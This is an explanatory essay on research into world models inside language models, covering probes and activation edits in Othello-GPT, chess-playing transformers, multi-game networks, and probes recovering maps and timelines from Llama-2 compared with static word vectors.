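# What Internal World Models Show About Language Model Understanding

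## What would it mean for a language model to contain a model of the world?

In AI research, a world model is an internal representation of some domain, such as a board game or the streets of a city, that a system uses to produce its output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have recovered board positions, maps, timelines and the contents of boxes described in a text from the numbers these models compute as they run. Much of this work uses small models trained only on game records or taxi routes, because researchers then know exactly what the "world" is and can check the model against it. Some people take the findings as evidence that language models understand part of what their text is about, while others think the findings show much less. The two camps disagree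 about facts and also use "world model" in different senses.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of them, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as an estimate of what comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a compact account of how one works. The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on the token's own numbers. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

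$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a$ is what the attention step adds and $f$ is what the feed-forward step adds. Researchers call the running total $h$ the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, an activation is a list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get one score for each vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

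Training adjusts these calculations to give a higher probability to the token that came next. It includes no labels for which board, city or person the text is about. If an activation carries such information, either the model computed it while making a prediction or it was already in the input.

To find out what information an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a small decoder that predicts some property from the activation. They might run a model on thousands of chess transcripts, record its activation after each move, train a probe to predict the piece on a given square, and score the probe on games held back from its training. If the probe succeeds, researchers call the property decodable. They keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the board itself from a bare record of the moves, and its success would not show that the language model had done so. A linear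 probe, for example, uses only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

For quantities, the usual score is R², the share of variation that the probe's predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. If a probe recovers the latitudes of cities with an R² of 0.9, its squared errors add up to a tenth of what one would get by guessing the average latitude every time.

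In an intervention, researchers edit a network's activations in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a classic case from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues had a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. If a representation passes such a test, the network causally uses it.

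### Surface statistics or the world behind the text

Researchers in this debate agree that language models predict well but disagree about how. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ask whether a network has memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations among tokens, or relies on an internal representation of the process that generates the sequences. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, gives an example of surface statistics from image classification. A network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training photographs of malignant lesions.

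Mitchell also describes two opposing views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text "is actually a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text must learn a compressed version of that world. Critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The debate has continued as models have become much stronger. Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that any sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues that language alone will not give a machine everything that thinking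 requires, and he counts world modelling among the abilities that draw on more than language.

The choice matters most for cases that training did not cover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. This suggests that we can easily test a system by asking it enough new questions and checking whether its answers are correct.

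### Why good answers do not settle it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could cope with every question but had no intelligence. English has finitely many words, so only finitely many typed conversations can fit into an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's side is sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have typed, and stores them on tape. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, it picks one that begins with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence. Its answers would be as good as Aunt Bertha's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. Whether behaviour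 is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it.

An obvious objection to Block's machine is that no one could build it. Block himself puts the number of conversations at about 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is challenging a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That logic seems right to me, but *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his description of the case, attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process.

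The size of the table matters for real language models. None has room for 10^1500 entries, so a model cannot be handling a new conversation by looking up a stored one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the sceptical picture of language models as a real-world approximation of Block's machine, with word-counts and shallow rules of thumb in place of the complete list. The serious alternative to a world model is a hybrid that Block himself sketched, with a small number of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words.

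The tests researchers use in practice are also much easier to fool than an hour of free conversation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but it names a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is illegal only once it is full. Failures can also be misleading, because, as Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) point out in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a model may give bad routes either because its internal map is bad or because the mechanisms that locate and steer it on a good map are faulty.

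### Competing definitions

If outputs don't settle whether a language model contains a world model, we need a definition narrow enough to exclude some models. The standard formal definition of a *world model* in planning research is a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the next state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, since the next state is then the text with that token added. Fitting the definition therefore doesn't show that a model represents a chess board or the streets of Manhattan.

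Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a more informative definition of a world model as a state space $\Phi$ and a mapping $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. In a taxi ride, the input is a list of turns and the state is the street corner where the taxi ends up. Many lists of turns lead to the same corner, and anything that depends only on the state must be the same for all of them. A model that has learned this structure should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't. Both Vafa papers judge this from a model's outputs. In the 2024 paper, a model recovers the world if, after any valid history, it can produce exactly the continuations the world allows. The 2025 paper examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task.

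Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look inside the network instead. They cut it at some layer, so that a first part turns the input into activations and a second part turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model if a simple decoder $g$ maps them to a simplified picture $M$ of the world, and this picture matches the one that a person could draw from the world directly. In the Amazon case the world includes the reviewers and their moods, $M$ is the mood of the writer, and $g$ reads off a single neuron. Since this alone would admit trivial cases, they add further conditions:

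- The world model is *learned* if an equally simple decoder could not have read $M$ from the raw input.
- It is *emergent* if $M$ is not sitting in the output either, as it would be in a network whose task was to label reviews by mood.
- It is *causal* if the value of $M$ predicts some aspect of the output, also when an experimenter changes that value.

Some definitions of a world model deliberately leave out any ability to work out what an action would do. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, consider this the most important part. They object that a board decoded from a game-playing model applies only to that one game and "lacks the generative mechanism underlying the token sequences". They propose a structural causal model instead, in which each variable takes its value from its direct causes plus an independent random term.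 In one of their Othello games, Black's second move is legal only because Black's first move flipped a particular disc, and White's move in between is irrelevant. A causal model of the game would show this with an arrow from Black's first move to the second and none from White's move, while a list of which squares are black and white would not show it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) makes the related argument that world models are dynamic, and that decoding states reveals little about the rules by which one state turns into the next.

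Tic-tac-toe illustrates the disagreement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts the game perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. Such a table is feasible because there are fewer than a million sequences. Suppose it lists the legal next moves after each one. By the 2024 definition of Vafa and colleagues, the program has recovered the world completely, because it allows exactly the moves that the rules allow. It even gives the same answer for "centre, top left, bottom right" as for "bottom right, top left, centre", which produce the same position. But the two answers are stored in separate rows, and they match only because whoever filled in the table followed the rules. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it is unhelpful to call this a model, and the table would fail the 2025 test of Vafa and colleagues because it cannot generalise.

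The verdicts change again if the table is replaced by a network whose activations hold the nine squares. Pieces in tic-tac-toe never move or change colour, so a weighted sum over the numbered list of moves is enough to give the position, and the "learned" condition fails for linear decoders. In Othello discs do change colour, and a decoded board can pass if editing it changes the predicted moves. Rohekar and colleagues would still require the mechanism that produces the moves.

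### Four separate questions

Much of the quarrel over whether language models "have" world models runs together questions that need different evidence.

A probe tests only whether information can be decoded from a model's activations. Vafa and colleagues note that several different descriptions of the state may be predictable from the same activations, in which case probing cannot show which of them the model relies on.

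Testing whether the model uses the information requires interventions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an extreme case in which one part of an activation holds a perfect world model, but the rest of the network reads only the other part. Every probe would succeed, yet editing the world model would not change the network's output.

A language model can use an internal representation that models its domain poorly. The representation is coherent if it treats all sequences that lead to the same state alike and distinguishes different states. A few successful edits to the representation do not show that it is coherent. Neither does predicting legal next moves, because in Connect Four a model that guesses uniformly among the columns will usually pick a legal move without tracking the board. Detecting incoherence requires testing longer continuations or new tasks.

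Researchers who have addressed the other three questions disagree about whether to talk of understanding at all. Li and colleagues would drop the word because they think asking whether a network "understands" its input only creates misunderstandings. Beckmann and Queloz keep it. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and they distinguish a grasp of concepts, of the current state of the world, and of general principles. They tie each of these to a kind of internal organisation that researchers can look for. Block's argument gives some support to examining a model's internals, but it sets no threshold for understanding. He said his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admitted he could not say what this richness consists of.

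## What was found inside models trained on Othello and chess games?

The best-studied case of a world model inside a transformer comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello. Black and White take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board, with Black moving first. The board starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

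A move can therefore change discs far from the new one, and the same disc may change colour many times. A game record lists only the squares where players placed their discs, so working out who owns a given square requires replaying the game.

### A network that sees only lists of moves

Li and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and nothing in the input indicated that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games. Another learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. Random play is useful here because it involves no strategy, so the best a network can do is spread its probability over only the legal moves, which is hard without tracking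 the board.

On games held back from training, the most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions from the excluded games would also have occurred in the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network's input contains only the moves, not the board.

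Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. The fair comparison is with probes trained on an untrained network, because its activations still contain the moves in scrambled form, and a probe can partly tell from them which squares are full. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time, which is too easy to beat. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

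| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes hardly improved on the untrained baseline. Two-layer probes, which can compute more than a weighted sum, recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on synthetic games. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, so the probes were not replaying the game themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

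### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network uses this board, they edited it during a run. A small position shows how this works. Suppose Black has opened with C5, which turned the white disc on D5 black. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and White is to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | ● | |
| **D** | | ● | ● | |
| **E** | | ○ | ● | |

White's only disc is on E4, and White has three legal moves: C4 (trapping D4), C6 (trapping D5) and E6 (trapping E5). Now suppose that D5 were white. C6 would become illegal because it would no longer trap anything. B5, D3 and F5 would become legal because White could use D5 as the far end of a line. C4 and E6 would stay legal.

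The experiment makes this change inside the network while leaving the list of moves alone:

1. Run the network on the real moves up to a middle layer, and read the board from the last token's activation with the probe.
2. Choose a target board $B'$ that differs from the real one in a single square, here D5.
3. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe reports the target board:

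$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is what the probe reports, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that is from the target, and $\alpha$ is the size of a step.

4. Run the next layer, adjust its activation in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

The edit has to be repeated in step 4 because later layers also use earlier activations that still encode the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 at one layer and the next layer flipped it back. The edit lasted only after they repeated it at later layers. Editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but not the model's predictions.

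To score the network, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves left out. The example has five legal moves. A network that used the edited board would make no errors, while one that ignored the edit would still have C6 among its top five in place of a legal move, making at least two errors.

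The board after Black's first move always has four black discs and one white one, so the edited position in the example can't occur in a real game, and no stored list of replies could cover it. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable positions and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 when its unedited predictions were scored against the same boards. The unreachable positions are the best evidence in the paper that the network applies something like the rules of Othello to its internal board, because it gave the right moves for boards that no training game could have contained.

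The same method shows which squares matter to a given prediction. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost all the squares that mattered were ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned from players who were trying to win.

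### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Steps 3 and 4 use a powerful optimisation method, which might push activations into states unlike anything in a normal run. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a far simpler edit is enough. They used the same trained network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move.

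With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes for black and white reached 75.0% on the same network, and two-layer probes for black and white 98.7%. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

where $p_{\text{mine}}$ is the direction that the probe had learned for "mine" on that square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left only 0.02 errors.

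The labels make so much difference because the network predicts moves for both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. When discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", the same rule applies on every turn. But a disc's label then changes with every move, even if the disc is not flipped. In the example, D5 is "yours" on White's turn and "mine" when it is Black's turn again. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe has to combine its label with whose turn it is, because a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. A weighted sum cannot compute this, but a two-layer probe can, and the earlier probes probably did.

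A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong labels, and a more powerful probe may succeed by converting information that the network holds in a different form. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or equally a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravitation uses. Section 1's condition that a *simple* decoder must be able to read a world model has the same weakness, because whether a decoder counts as simple depends on what one asks it to read.

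Beckmann and Queloz find the linear result philosophically significant because a deep network could have encoded the board in a tangled form, but this one encodes it in a format that matches the game's logic as a human player would see it. They repeated the probing and plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions. Neighbouring squares lay next to each other, reproducing the board's grid. I would put less weight on the grid than on the edits, because Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even when they probed an untrained network. Part of the pattern may come from the games, in which the contents of neighbouring squares are correlated.

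Researchers have since found linear representations of the board in much smaller networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a transformer with one layer and one attention head has one, and it becomes clearer with depth. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that using a separate probe for each square misses some of the structure, since squares and colours are distinct concepts. The board doesn't account for everything the network does, because from about move 30 the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board.

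### Chess, and the strength of the players

Researchers used chess in this work before Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training transformers on chess games because the notation lets researchers test what a model knows about the board with simple prompts. The paper didn't examine what the models' activations contained.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million online chess games, partly to settle a doubt about Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the version trained on human games, which suggested that clear internal representations of the board might appear only with synthetic data. Karvonen suspected that the human Othello data set was too small, and used about 120 times as many games. The networks, with 8 and 16 layers,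 read games one character at a time and predicted the next character. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Following the "mine" and "yours" finding, Karvonen trained separate linear probes for White's turns and Black's turns. Each probe classified every square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours). The probes were right for 99.6% of squares on the larger network, compared with 74.7% on an untrained one.

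Karvonen intervened by finding a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracting the vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream. The game record still implied that the pawn was there. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were ones that moved the missing piece. The effect was clear but less clean than in Othello. After one such edit, the network's representation of the other pawns also became less distinct.

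The chess networks also represented the players' skill. The games came from real people, and a strong player and a beginner will often make different moves in the same position, so estimating skill helps a network predict the next move. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network, a smaller gap than for probes of the board.

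A second intervention showed that the network uses this estimate. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak players, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations. From the normal starting position, adding this vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The likely explanation is that random moves look like bad play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak, and a network trained to predict what comes next will continue a weak game with weak moves. Its ordinary play therefore understates its ability.

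A probe that gets 99.6% of squares right would get all 64 right in only 77% of positions if its errors were independent, though in practice they probably cluster. Karvonen tested the board probes on human games like those in the training data, and high accuracy on such games may not carry over to others. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to predict the correct board after every move and counted a prediction as right only if the whole state was correct, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest networks, a transformer and three recurrent designs, scored at least 99.95% on human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% on random legal games cut to the same lengths. On full-length random games, the best network scored only about 80%, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shortened games fell to 61.2%. Near-perfect accuracy on familiar games can therefore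 hide gaps in how a network applies the rules, even when it was trained to get the board right.

### Seven language models on one game

The Othello result could still be specific to a single small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They used each model with and without its earlier training on text.

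With all the synthetic games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%, and even with 2 million they ranged from 8% to 17%. When models trained on the full data had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6%. Earlier training on text usually didn't help and often hurt, though Mistral was a partial exception. With 200,000 synthetic games, LLaMA-2 had an error rate of 33.4% if it had first learned from text and 16.9% if it had not.

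Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether the models had learned the same thing. They ran two models on the same games, found the linear map that best aligned one model's final-layer activations with the other's, and measured how similar the aligned activations were. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the probing studies provided.

I don't think the similarity between these models is good evidence that they track the board. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared had seen only 20,000 games each, and after that many synthetic games they still chose an illegal move between a quarter and two fifths of the time. GPT-2 and Bart reached a similarity of 93.1% when their error rates were 26.8% and 31.7%, so they can't have shared an accurate board that they used well to choose moves. Activations in the final layer are also close to the output,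 so two models that make similar predictions will tend to look alike there, whether or not either tracks the board. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit any activations. Their results do show that many architectures can learn to play legal moves, given enough games.

### Two sets of rules in one network

A general language model has to deal with many subjects at once, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, came closer to that situation by training one network on two games. Besides standard Othello they used three variants:

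- *NoMidFlip* changes the colour of only the two outermost trapped discs in a line.
- *DelFlank* removes trapped discs from the board, starts from a different position, and allows a move next to any disc of one's own.
- *Iago* keeps the standard rules but shuffles the tokens, so that each square has a new name.

The networks were the same size as Othello-GPT and were trained on 20 million games of each kind. Their predictions were close to the best possible for both games.

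The network mostly shared one board across the games instead of keeping a separate one for each. The probe directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). For DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67, yet probes trained on standard Othello could edit the DelFlank board almost as well as DelFlank's own probes. For Iago the raw similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. A rotation raised it to 0.98, while the same procedure raised random directions only to 0.68. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network standard Othello games, rotated its activations mid-run, and got nearly perfect predictions for Iago. The arrangement of the board thus did not depend on which token stood for which square.

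Sharing creates a difficulty when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. This is common with NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles it to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond to squares that differ between the two games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% went to moves legal in standard Othello. Steering these components could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

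The results were different for DelFlank, whose games soon diverge from standard Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both games after ten moves. On the rare sequences that stay legal in both, probes recovered the standard Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. For most of training, keeping an accurate DelFlank board in such cases would have done little to improve the network's predictions, and that board degraded. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, so we don't know what happens with a thousand sets of rules, some common and some rare.

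### From one game to general text

I think these experiments settle a dispute that people used to argue mostly from intuition. A transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn to compute the state behind a sequence and use it. The results of editing the network's internal board to positions no legal game can reach are hard to explain if it has only learned which tokens tend to follow which.

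These results don't show whether models trained on general text do the same for the things they read about, which is harder than tracking a board game. The moves of a game determine the board completely, and every token is relevant to it. A news story mentions a small part of a situation, leaves the rest open, and may be wrong. Karvonen similarly notes that chess has none of the ambiguity of natural language.

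Othello-GPT also had about 25 million parameters for a single game and 20 million examples of it. The championship version, trained on less than a hundredth of the data, made 500 times as many errors, and probes recovered its board much less accurately. A general model has far more parameters, but it uses them for many subjects, and its training data may include a given subject a few thousand times or only once. The DelFlank result suggests that it might model common situations well and rare ones poorly. More hopefully, the shared boards suggest that what it learns in one domain can help in another.

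Evidence from general-purpose language models is mixed and goes out of date quickly. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) tested how well such models could reconstruct chess positions from lists of moves and found that even GPT-4o did worse as the games grew longer. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Its failure also doesn't bear on the networks trained on a single game, which show what training can produce when a domain is dense and exact.

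The lesson about labels carries over most directly to language models. In Othello, researchers knew the true state of every square and still began with the wrong description of it. For most of what people write about, nobody has a list of the true states, let alone knows how a network might store them. Probes and edits are easiest to interpret where such a list exists, as it does for the locations of cities, the dates of events, and the contents of boxes in a story the researchers wrote.

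## Do language models hold maps and timelines, or only word associations?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the internal activations of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The probes worked very well. Researchers have since argued about why, because probes can also recover a less accurate map from fixed word vectors, which involve no language model.

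### A map and a timeline from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark put together six lists of names, three of places and three of people or works with dates. The world list mixed cities with lakes, islands and buildings, and left out anything whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They ran each name through the model, saved the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe:

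$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one name, the matching row of $Y$ holds its true coordinates or date, and $W$ holds the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights to limit how much noise the probe memorises, since each activation has at least 4,096 numbers. The table gives R² on names held out of training, for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

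| List | Names | Probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
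| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes barely improved on these scores. Accuracy rose over the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores. The New York results were poor, as expected for schools and bridges that few texts mention.

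### Country labels can pass for a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could produce a world map from a model that holds no coordinates. Suppose the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, such as "is in France." A probe trained on true coordinates could multiply each feature by that country's average latitude and add up the results. The output would look like a world map, but the geography would come from the probe's training data.

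To test for this, they trained probes on data that left out every place in one country, then used the probes to predict where those places were. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, the average score worsened from 0.07 with the country included to 0.16 without it. The probes tended to put the left-out countries in the right position relative to the rest of the world but at the wrong coordinates. In the equivalent test for historical figures, leaving out everyone from the same century barely changed the score, from 0.115 to 0.119.

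"Language Models Represent Space and Time" found that probes could roughly place locations in countries left out of their training. It called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since yes-or-no features at several levels, such as country and continent, could give the same result. If the activations mark Lima as South American as well as Peruvian, a probe that has never seen Peru can still put it on the right continent. The probes also carried over fairly well from some kinds of place to others, such as from cities to natural landmarks, but less well between songs, films and books.

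They also looked for evidence that the model uses the information the probes read, and found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. In one experiment they gave the 7B model the name of a song, film or book and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set one "time neuron" to a series of fixed values. The decade the model predicted as most likely changed with the value in every case. When they set "space neurons" to zero, the predictions that worsened most included climate categories and the word "Europe" after phrases such as "the highest mountain in".

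These edits show that something related to time and place affects the output, but not that it is a coordinate, because editing a neuron that responds to the vocabulary of a decade, or to Europe as a region, would have much the same effects. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjectured that these ingredients belong to a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction, but said they had not shown this.

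### The same probes on fixed word vectors

Researchers knew long before Llama-2 that word statistics contain geography. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using only which words appear in the same passages. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, a standard set of static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur near it. Gurnee and Tegmark discounted this earlier work because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and, in Liétard's case, models at least 200 times smaller than the largest Llama-2. However, they did not test static embeddings on their own lists.

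*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested word vectors on the world places and the historical figures, with the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. A name of several words was represented by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order. Three standard sets of vectors gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 and 0.78 in Barenholtz's own run, close to the published results.

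The vectors reflect the vocabulary that surrounds a place name. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "purdue" and "ucla", and southern ones to "mozambican" and "dengue". For the best single words, this closeness correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. About a quarter of the names on the world list also included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so the name itself indicated the location.

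Averaged vectors don't distinguish between the many Washingtons a name could refer to, so Barenholtz added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec. It has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles connected to it by links. The comparison below covers only the names that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is an older and smaller language model.

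| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Llama-2-7B on year of death to within the margin of error, but Llama-2-7B is clearly better on places. The row for Pythia shows how R² can mislead, because Pythia ties with the article vectors on R² even though its typical error is only half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong side of the world can cancel out greater precision everywhere else.

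The language models' lead over static embeddings comes from the processing in their layers. Averaging Llama-2-7B's input vectors for a name's tokens, before any layer processes them, gave scores of 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings.

### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how a map can come out of word counts. They start from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict, and suppose that for words on a shared scale this depends only on the distance between them:

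$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} = C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and $C$ is some function of distance. For example, April and May should appear together more often than April and October, and about as often as May and June.

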